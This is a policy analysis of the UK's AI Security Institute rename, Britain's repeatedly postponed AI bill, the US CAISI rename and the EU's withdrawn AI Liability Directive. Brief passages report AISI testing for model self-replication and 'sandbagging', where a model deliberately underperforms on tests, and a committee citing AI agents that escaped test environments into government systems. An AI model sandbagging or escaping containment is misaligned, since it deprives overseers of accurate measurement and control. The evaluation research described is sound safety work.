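A reasonable reply to Birtwistle is that many biased systems are ordinary programs bought by a council or an employer, and a small team of specialists in the most advanced models is not the obvious body to check them. This reply is weaker for chatbots, because employers and officials now use the same few advanced models for all kinds of decisions, and AISI sees those models before almost anyone else.

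Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, worried instead about the work with the defence laboratory, which she saw as a sign that Britain was preparing to use advanced AI in defence. She thinks this use is dangerous, partly because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed research into these risks but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to the models being declared safe too early, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships. AISI does not certify models, but a company can still tell customers that AISI tested its product, and many of them will take that as an endorsement.

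On the opposite side, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, wanted Britain to put adoption ahead of risk and thought the government had changed too little. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), its head of digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, said that Kyle was "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks when he should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good ways of using AI.

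### What AISI has done since

The best check on Kyle's promise is AISI's own work after February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The first three are about security in the ordinary sense, while the last three are largely about safety. Societal resilience, which was new that year, covers people's overreliance on AI, disruption to the labour market, and instability in markets where many AI agents interact. AISI thus gave up its work on bias but took on other harms to society after the change of name.

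According to the agenda, the team working on autonomous systems uses methods from nuclear power and aviation to map how control over an AI system could fail. It breaks each dangerous ability into smaller skills, then tests models for those skills on mock websites and networks that it builds, both before and after the models are released. One set of 50 tasks measures whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. The team also studies "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. Researchers were studying these problems under the name of AI safety long before 2025.

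The criminal misuse team's early method was simpler. AISI worked with other government bodies to write questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. It reworded the questions many times, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. This measures whether a model will help, but not whether the help would work. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and that they tested only single text exchanges.

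The institute's staffing and funding fit the same pattern as its agenda. It had 23 technical researchers in early 2024. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to its ministry's annual report (DSIT, 2026). AISI clearly did not shrink, but some of its growth came before the renaming, so the growth does not show that the security label brought in money. The AI Security Institute's *About* page puts its funding at £66 million a year. DSIT has set aside £240 million for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. If the two figures count the same things, the budget is falling slightly, and inflation will reduce its value further.

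AISI is also distributing more than £15 million in grants for research into reducing AI risks. Its stated research areas include alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned), both of which concern risks that can arise without a human attacker.

Its publications cover a similar range. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has separate chapters on loss of control, societal impacts and open-source models. The UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's researchers have also published a large study on how chatbots persuade people in *Science*. In July 2026, AISI warned that developers and governments may underestimate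 a model's cyber abilities if they use too little computing power in tests (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has carried out the instruction to test models from any country. By October 2026 it had compared the cyber abilities of two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, with those of the best closed models. The Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Kyle had said in Munich that Britain could not discuss such results publicly and would share them with allies, so AISI was more open about this comparison than he had promised. But its research agenda leaves out the details of its work on chemistry and biology, so outsiders cannot check the quality of that work.

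DSIT's 2025 tender for outside researchers, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, uses the institute's new name but repeats its 2023 mission statement almost word for word.

AISI's access to models has been less stable than its work. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The Trump administration reversed its decision the next month, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second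 Act*, count 17 days in which AISI lacked assured access, but still consider the institute highly effective.

Describing AI as a matter of national security may win the trust of defence officials, but the episode shows that it also gives an ally a reason to keep a powerful model to itself for a while. If Kyle hoped the new name would protect AISI's relations with Washington, it did not do so reliably.

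### The American institute

The United States made a sharper break with the past when it renamed its own AI Safety Institute on 3 June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's tasks, which include assessing adversaries' AI, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensuring American dominance of international standards. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The statement does not mention loss of control, which Kyle had called catastrophic.

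Observers disagreed about how much had changed in America too. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's list of tasks supports Carvao's reading. Britain's AISI has no comparable duty to oppose other countries' rules or promote British technology.

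### Why Kyle changed the name

Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why he acted when he did. Vance's speech did not prompt the change, because no ministry can set up a team with the Home Office and negotiate an agreement with Anthropic in three days. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 is a more plausible influence. It gave officials three months to consider how the word "safety", and any work on bias, would look to the new administration. They were not copying CAISI, which did not exist until almost four months after the renaming.

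Neither the government nor its critics cite a letter or meeting in which an American official or a company asked for the change. The Anthropic agreement shows that the company had access to Kyle's department, but it is hard to see what Anthropic would have gained from the new name, and the company kept working with AISI.

Kyle's choice of what to cut is stronger evidence. AISI's tests were voluntary and cost firms little, so narrowing its work did little to reduce their burden and help British growth. If he had feared that testing would help China win, he would have reduced it for the most advanced models, but AISI tested more of them. He dropped the two subjects that most annoyed the Trump administration. AISI had barely worked on one, and the other had never been in its remit. This looks like a gesture to Washington that required little change to AISI's work, though Kyle might have done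 the same simply to keep his scientists out of political arguments at home.

Britain had also moved towards the language of security earlier, when neither Trump nor DeepSeek could have been the reason. In September 2023, while Joe Biden was US president, Sunak's government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security".

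The institute already spent most of its effort on the dangers that Kyle put first, so the internal explanation accounts for most of the substance of the change. A wish for American goodwill and investment probably influenced the wording and timing. Rivalry with China may explain the order to test foreign models, which added to AISI's work. The renaming was a small retreat because people lost only the prospect that government scientists would examine the most powerful models for bias.

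## Britain's postponed AI bill

AISI could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed, both before and after it was renamed. Labour's manifesto for the general election of July 2024, which it won, promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech two weeks after the election, which set out its plans for the new session of Parliament, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of planned bills included none on AI.

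The planned bill was short. According to The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025), it would have required companies to hand over large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for AISI to test. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed in November 2023 to submit their models before release. Jackson (2025) explained in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that the bill would have made this voluntary promise a legal duty. That would have added little burden for companies that cooperated, and its value lay in binding any that stopped. The government never published a draft, so it is unclear whether AISI could also have blocked a release.

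### Two postponements

Ministers first meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In November Peter Kyle said he would legislate within the next year, and in December he gave MPs the impression that the text was well advanced. In February 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs that "there is no bill at the moment". On 24 February The Guardian reported that the bill would not be published before the summer.

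That report relied on three unnamed Labour sources. One said that a version of the bill had existed for months but was up in the air because of Trump, and that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A senior source said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". These accounts are hard to reconcile. Trump's election is a good explanation for shelving a workable draft, but if ministers had not decided what they wanted, the bill would have been late whoever won in America. Vallance's remark is consistent with either account. The government's spokesperson said only that ministers were refining their proposals and would hold a public consultation.

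In June the same newspaper reported a second postponement. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, and it would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, which unnamed sources expected to open around May 2026.

Until then copyright had been a separate matter. The government had proposed letting AI companies train models on published work unless the owner objected. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against the idea, as did the Daily Mail and the news publishers' association. In the first half of 2025 the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber, repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose whose work they had used. The dispute gave ministers good reason to want a single settlement, so it is a plausible domestic cause of the June postponement. It cannot explain the February postponement, because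 ministers were still keeping copyright separate from the AI bill. Ministers also chose to tie a fairly simple measure to a very difficult one, since sending a model to AISI does not depend on who owns the training data.

Kyle did not mention the bill when he spoke at a technology conference a few days later. In *Peter Kyle’s speech at London Tech Week 2025*, Kyle (2025) warned that governments preoccupied with risk move from caution to complacency and then to stagnation. He asked the companies in the audience to choose Britain for their data centres and AI training.

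### What Britain hoped to gain

The fullest British version of the growth argument is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Ministers took up all 50 of his recommendations. They cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that fully embracing AI could raise Britain's productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, and valued this gain at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade.

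Clifford argued that Britain would get these gains only if its businesses and public services adopted AI quickly and if some of the leading AI companies were British. Both needed computing power, so he proposed increasing the state's supply twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI Growth Zones" where data-centre developers would get planning permission and electricity faster. He called Britain's light regulation an advantage over stricter jurisdictions and wanted to preserve it. But he also wanted ministers to keep supporting and expanding AISI, and he thought well-designed regulation could speed adoption. He did not recommend dropping the bill on powerful models.

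The plan is a weak argument against that bill. Most of the productivity gains promised in the plan would come from hospitals, banks and factories using AI, while the bill would have placed duties on a few developers, nearly all of them foreign. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that estimated a five-year delay in rolling out AI would cost more than £150 billion. A testing requirement would have to delay models for years to cause a loss that large.

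A better argument is that companies might invest elsewhere. Britain was already at a disadvantage. Computing pointed out that British electricity prices are among the highest in the world and that carbon taxes add to the cost of running a data centre. Someone worried about losing data centres might well have wanted to avoid giving investors even a small extra reason to hesitate.

During Trump's state visit in September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to work together on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, including £22 billion from Microsoft over four years and £5 billion from Google over two.

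Those sums gave ministers a reason to avoid annoying American companies, but they do not show that the companies would have stayed away if Britain had passed the bill. About half of Microsoft's total was for running its British operations, which it would have had to pay for anyway. The agreement did not mention an AI bill. In France, Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment six months after the AI Act had become law there. American goodwill towards Britain did not last either. In December 2025, according to press reports, Washington suspended work on the deal because of wider trade disputes, including one over Britain's digital services tax.

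### The Paris declaration

Britain had already publicly sided with the United States on 11 February 2025, when both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Guardian counted 66 other countries that endorsed it, including China.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The prime minister's spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. The US government did not explain its own refusal at the time, so observers inferred its reasons from JD Vance's speech against heavy regulation.

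Britain's stated reason was that the declaration was too thin, while Vance thought that foreign governments were regulating too much. The British explanation is at least consistent with Kyle's decision three days later to rename AISI and put national security first. But if the government found the declaration weak on governance, an obvious remedy was to introduce its own bill, and within two weeks the press was reporting that it had postponed that bill.

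The refusal to sign the non-binding declaration is therefore reasonable evidence that ministers cared what Washington thought of them, but poor evidence about the bill, because signing would not have obliged Britain to legislate.

### Objections in Parliament and among the public

Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science and technology committee, had understood in late 2024 that the bill was coming soon, but by March 2025 she doubted it. Her committee asked Vallance why there was no bill, and whether the reason was Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation. Jackson quotes the department as saying that it was refining proposals to "incentivise innovation and investment" and would consult in due course. The department did not say whether the American criticism was the reason, but its reply confirms that ministers were considering investment.

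Onwurah made a broader case a year later, after the 2026 Munich Security Conference. She called the EU's AI rules "much maligned" and noted that three American states had begun to implement AI regulation that year. She thought Europe could not match what the big technology companies had already spent on AI, but could have a "second mover advantage". If American states also impose duties on AI developers, it becomes harder to argue that a modest British duty would drive them away.

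Polls suggest that most people in Britain agree with her about the need for rules. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, surveyed 3,513 people across the UK. When asked which measures from a list would make them more comfortable with AI, 72 per cent chose laws and regulation, more than chose any other measure and up from 62 per cent in the previous survey two years earlier. 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

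In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. That requirement is much stricter than a duty to submit a model for testing. ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, commissioned the poll.

These majorities are large enough to be convincing even with considerable doubt about the wording. The bigger problem is that the questions don't mention any drawbacks of regulation. A respondent who wants laws on AI might answer differently if told that new models would reach Britain six months late, or that a data centre would go to France. The polls also give little indication of how much people care, and ministers can disregard an 87 per cent majority for a long time if few of those people change their vote over AI.

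### Ministers' position in 2026

Parliament's next session opened in 2026, and the comprehensive bill has still not appeared. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished the technology ministry that had been preparing the bill. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers immediately pressed the new government to clarify its strategy and funding for AI and science.

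Burnham appointed Kanishka Narayan AI minister, and Narayan said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". One reason he gave was that British copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, about this claim, and Buyers thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim from the copyright owners.

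Copyright, once a reason to expand the bill, had thus become an argument against having one. Even if Narayan was right about the law, his argument would not help much, because British companies and public bodies use models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, for example, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

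On 12 October, Narayan sounded readier to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), although he added that no country could deal with the technology alone. He compared AISI to the four factory inspectors of 1833, whom the state appointed because earlier laws had achieved little without enforcers. The comparison supports the bill, perhaps more than he intended, because Parliament created those inspectors by statute and gave them the right to enter mills, whereas AISI still needs an invitation to gain access.

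His written statement to Parliament that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), did not announce an AI bill. It proposed using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and protects essential services such as health, energy and water. A week later the government tabled an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how cyber incidents involving AI occur and preventing them from happening again, with details to follow in secondary legislation.

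Smith (2026) reads the amendment much more broadly in a critical opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If an energy company used an AI model, the government could treat the developer as a critical supplier, inspect it wherever it was based, require tests and impose sanctions. On this reading, ministers were seeking much of what the postponed bill would have given them, but through a law on a different subject. Powers tied to essential services would still not guarantee that AISI saw every advanced model before release.

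The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, seven of whose eleven members were Labour, wanted the government to go further. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the committee published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to halt a deployment. The MPs also based their case on growth, citing an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, not far below the figure ministers had used for the Action Plan. But, like Kyle in Munich, they thought that adoption depended on trust, and they said that trust had been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped test environments and got into government systems. A second committee, on human rights, had called for comprehensive AI legislation in September. The government replied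 on 20 November by pointing to existing regulators.

Ten days later Burnham told senior MPs that humans must stay in control of AI. According to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he had just confirmed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He also read out a letter from AISI warning that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by committee member Liam Byrne, lists Burnham's four principles as control at every level, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good".

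Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on common safeguards at its summit that November. When asked about a British bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that he gave no timetable. The journalist Shehab Khan objected that "principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026).

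The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December. He told the BBC that if Britain legislated, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models", and he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying managing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. The testing duty was the core of the 2024 plan, so if Reynolds speaks for the government, it has given up the original bill, though Burnham may still introduce a different one.

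### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Reynolds's point is serious because Britain is a small market compared with the EU or the United States, and a company that disliked its rules could launch there last or not at all. Constantin also cites a report in The Guardian that officials, again unnamed, fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator.

The available figures suggest a smaller danger than he described. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames regulation for the British delays, but Britain has no AI law, so other laws or something else must have caused them. The EU has an AI law, and its rate is four percentage points higher. The comparison counts every release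 equally, so it could hide a long delay to one very powerful model, but developers don't appear to have abandoned the British market.

AISI could also lose its access without a law. The White House interrupted it in September 2026, when Britain had placed no legal duty on AI companies. Narayan told Parliament that keeping access to models before release had taken weeks of work with the companies and the American government. A British statute could not have forced the American government to relent, but it would have given the companies a legal reason to cooperate. At present, their cooperation is voluntary. In response to Reynolds, Byrne argues that Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in Britain, wherever its maker is based.

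### What moved the bill

The first missed deadline had at least one domestic cause. Labour took office four months before Trump's election and published no proposals in that time. A short bill on a manifesto subject could have moved faster, so the senior source's claim of "no hard proposals" is easy to believe. American pressure is a better explanation for the next stage, between December, when Kyle was confident about the bill, and February, when Vallance said there was no bill. But that explanation depends heavily on unnamed Labour sources. No minister has confirmed it publicly, and no published letter or meeting note shows an American official or a company asking Britain to drop the bill.

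In his later explanation, Reynolds admitted that foreign companies' possible reactions limit what Parliament can safely do. This is a rather embarrassing admission from a named minister, which makes it more credible as an account of his own motives. It is weaker evidence of Kyle's motives nearly two years earlier, under another prime minister.

Fear of losing models and investment also explains the choice of what to postpone better than a general wish to please Washington does. The bill would mainly have affected American developers of advanced AI. Yet Narayan boasted in October of having banned AI tools that make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, of standing up to "the richest man in the world", and of announcing a social media ban for under-16s. These measures also affect American companies, and they are closer to the rules on online platforms that Vance had attacked.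 Ministers were willing to quarrel with those companies over children and sexual abuse, but were more careful with the few whose models they thought the country could not do without.

Burnham's account makes it hard to attribute the absence of a bill in late 2026 to lobbying by those developers. He told Byrne that some people in the industry were worried about the pace of development and had said that intervention was needed. They may have meant an international agreement, which would also bind their competitors, and a company can want that while opposing a separate British test.

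American pressure alone was not enough to stop such rules, since the EU faced the same American government and still applied its duties on general-purpose AI models in August 2025. But the EU had a much larger market to bargain with, and its duties were already law, so keeping them required no new decision, whereas British ministers could avoid new rules by not introducing a bill.

China had little to do with the early delays, since the bill had missed its Christmas deadline before DeepSeek released R1. Reynolds did bring up China in December 2026, saying that much of the AI race was about competition between great powers. He worried that the United States and China would carry on regardless, leaving Britain with rules and no one to apply them to. His argument was unusual in that he did not claim a British law would help China win.

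## Liability for harm: the withdrawn directive

The EU published the text of its AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people win compensation when AI harmed them. The British government never published its AI bill, so nobody can say exactly what people in Britain went without.

The Commission wrote the directive to accompany the AI Act, which aims to prevent harm and is enforced by public authorities. *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, points out that the Act gives victims few rights beyond complaining to those authorities and asking for an explanation. An authority can fine a company without the victim receiving anything, so victims who want compensation have to sue under another law.

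### Why harm from AI is hard to prove

Under the ordinary liability rules in most European countries, someone who carelessly harms a stranger must pay for the damage. The victim usually has to prove that the other person was at fault, that damage occurred, and that the fault caused it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, witnesses can provide most of the proof.

AI makes it harder for victims to prove who is liable for harm. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) attributes this to the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI systems. Even the engineers who built a model often can't explain why it produced a particular output. One company may have trained it, another adapted it and a third used it, and each can blame the others. The companies that the victim might sue hold the best evidence, such as test results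 and records of the training data. Victims may have to pay an expert before they know whether they have a case, or against whom, and few people would take that risk for a modest loss.

### Disclosure and presumption

The draft left each country to decide what counts as fault and damage. It changed only how victims could prove a claim, by giving them access to evidence and a presumption about causation.

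Under Article 3, people who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could ask its provider or deployer for the relevant evidence. If the company refused, they could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing. They had to present enough facts to make a claim plausible, and the court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If a company being sued disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the duty in question, unless the company proved otherwise.

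Article 4 concerned causation, which in an AI case has two links: a company's fault affects the system's output, and the output then harms someone. The article helped only with the first link. A court would presume that the fault had affected the output if:

- the claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3;
- the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output;
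- the claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The fault had to be a breach of a duty meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. For providers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted, such as using poor training data or making human oversight impossible. Failing to register a system would not have counted, since that could hardly have changed the system's output.

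The presumption also had exceptions, which the European Commission kept in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a version updated to match the final AI Act. For a high-risk system, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, it applied only if the court found that proving the link was excessively difficult for the claimant. A defendant could always rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

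These exceptions might have cancelled much of the help. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a collection of comments from 14 governments, Austria asked whether a company that disclosed its evidence under Article 3 would then escape the presumption under Article 4. The Dutch government gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have failed. The parents would have had to prove that the software was the cause before the presumption could help them. The government feared that the draft's conditions would increase the burden of proof in the Netherlands.

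### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for an accounting job, and the employer uses another company's software to score CVs and reject those with low scores. The software, trained on past hiring decisions, marks down gaps in employment. It rejects her because she spent years at home with small children, although she meets every requirement in the advertisement. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) also used AI recruitment as an example of where the directive would help.

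Under the draft, she could have asked the employer and the software company for evidence about the system. If they refused, a court could have ordered disclosure, because hiring is one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. She would first have had to make her claim plausible, perhaps by showing that less qualified applicants without career breaks got interviews. If the documents showed that the training data fell short of the AI Act's standards, and the court thought it reasonably likely that the poor data had lowered her score, the court would have presumed that the data had done so. The company could have rebutted the presumption by scoring her CV with a corrected version of the software and showing that she still failed. She would also have had to prove a loss that her country's law compensates, such as losing a real chance of getting the job.

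The draft directive's preamble excluded damage from a human decision in which AI only supplied information or advice. A job applicant could therefore have lost her case if a recruiter had looked at her AI score and clicked "reject". Belgium objected, citing the law professor Philipp Hacker's warning that companies could avoid liability by having people rubber-stamp the machine's output. According to Verfassungsblog, courts could have narrowed this exception by following a Court of Justice ruling on credit scores, but someone would have had to litigate the point first.

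The Product Liability Directive would hardly help the rejected job applicant. Its revised version applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and makes producers pay for damage from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But it covers only personal injury, damage to property that is not used commercially, and loss of data. It excludes violations of personality rights, such as privacy, and purely financial loss, such as the wages from a job she did not get, so she could use it only if the rejection had made her medically ill. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could use the directive, though producers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

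Without the directive, a job applicant rejected by software has to rely on national law, and her position depends on the country and the reason for her rejection. EU equality law already eases the burden of proof in discrimination cases, so if she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. Czechia asked how the draft directive's presumption would fit with such rules. The equality rules would not help an applicant whose degree the software had simply misread.

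National rules on evidence and legal costs also vary. French judges can order people to hand over evidence before a trial and can presume causation, while Austria generally doesn't allow claimants to collect evidence before they sue. In Finland, a claimant who sues the wrong company must pay that company's legal costs and cannot recover them from the right one later.

| | Draft directive | Product Liability Directive | National law alone |
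|---|---|---|---|
| Does she have to prove fault? | Yes, unless the defendant defies a disclosure order | No, but she has to prove a defect | Usually, with easier rules for discrimination |
| Can she get evidence before suing? | Yes, about high-risk systems | No, only once she has sued | In some countries |
| Who has to prove whether the fault affected her score? | The defendant, if she meets the conditions | Nobody, since fault is irrelevant | Usually she does |
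| Can she recover lost wages? | If national law allows it | No | If national law allows it |

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much victims of discrimination by AI lost when the Commission withdrew the draft directive. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that these victims still have recourse under national law, and that differences between countries do not usually change the outcome much. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, argues that neither the Product Liability Directive nor national law satisfactorily resolves some cases, such as that of a discriminatory hiring tool (CEPS 2025). But it also considered the Commission's draft too cautious.

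The directive could hardly have helped anyone bring a case before 2028. Parliament planned to vote on it in February 2026, and the Commission had proposed giving governments two years after its entry into force to write it into national law. It would have covered only damage that occurred after those two years.

### How the proposal fell

Parliament and the Council first put the proposal aside until they had finished the AI Act. Sasdelli writes in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, an account from the law firm Bird & Bird, that diplomats were openly indifferent to it. When talks resumed in 2024, the indifference turned into opposition. France later recalled that at a meeting on 17 May, most governments had expressed major reservations about continuing. The Commission still sent out its updated version in July.

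In October 2024 the French government wrote that special fault rules for AI did "not seem justified", because existing law offered victims several routes to compensation, and asked the Council not to resume negotiations. Bertuzzi (2024), in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive*, reported that even governments sympathetic to the draft's aims found it too complex. Sweden wanted to remove the presumptions because they conflicted with its judges' freedom to assess evidence, and Finland strongly opposed disclosure before trial. Several governments, by contrast, worried that the draft did too little for victims. Latvia wanted the Council to consider liability without fault, especially for AI systems that the AI Act bans. According to MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*, several states again questioned the draft's added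 value at a meeting on 11 November.

Parliament was also divided. Its research service suggested in September 2024 that the directive should also cover general-purpose AI and other software. Denmark resisted this idea, fearing that makers of low-risk products would feel pressure to pay for safeguards designed for high-risk ones. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, drafted an opinion for the internal market committee (IMCO) urging Parliament to reject the directive. According to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, he argued that it was premature, lacked supporting evidence and could harm innovation and competitiveness.

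The lead committee, legal affairs, was still preparing to work on the directive. Its rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, had been calling for AI liability rules since 2020. On 21 January he and his adviser Kai Zenner asked the public for views and published a timetable. *AI liability directive*, an official European Parliament history of the file, shows that he planned to publish a draft report in June 2025 and hold a committee vote in January 2026.

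The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February. In an annex to its work programme, it gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, was defending the directive in public that same day.

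Voss accused the Commission on LinkedIn of choosing legal uncertainty and a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only the big technology companies. The post disappeared within a day. Nannini suspects that the leaders of Voss's party group, the European People's Party (EPP), pressured him, but offers no proof. In April, Voss and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei wrote to the Commission that negotiators had left safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them. They asked for new liability rules in the coming digital omnibus.

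IMCO adopted its opinion on 20 May by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. Nannini, relying on a press report, writes that IMCO voted to continue working on the rules, but Parliament's history of the directive contradicts this.

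The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the notice on 6 October, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, a post by the private international lawyers' association EAPIL. Parliament could still have challenged the decision in court, but its legal affairs committee voted against doing so on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

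### Why the Commission dropped it

The Commission's official reason was a prediction, since governments had held only preliminary talks and Parliament had not taken a position, but it was a reasonable one. Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden had all criticised important parts of the draft. Together they have about 40 per cent of the EU's population, more than the 35 per cent needed to block a law, so the draft would probably have failed as it stood. A simpler version might have passed, because Italy would have accepted a limited presumption, and without Italy the critics' share falls to about 27 per cent. Much would have depended on Germany and Spain, which are not among the 14 governments whose comments the Council collected.

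The governments' objections were almost entirely legal. Denmark mentioned costs for suppliers, and Sweden worried that small firms would have to produce too many documents, but none of the 14 argued that Europe was falling behind in AI. All of them wrote before DeepSeek released R1 and before Vance spoke in Paris. Their objections are the best evidence for the internal explanation, because the governments were writing for each other and had no need to please the public or Washington. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* acknowledges the pressure from the United States and big technology companies, but says the directive was "always on shaky ground".

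Weak support explains why the Commission could easily drop the proposal, but not why it did so in February 2025. It could have waited for Voss's report or left the draft in the Council for years. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU’s AI liability law dropped*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, pushed strongly for withdrawal and that McGrath was not fully invested in defending the proposal. McGrath may have defended it in public without fighting hard for it inside the Commission.

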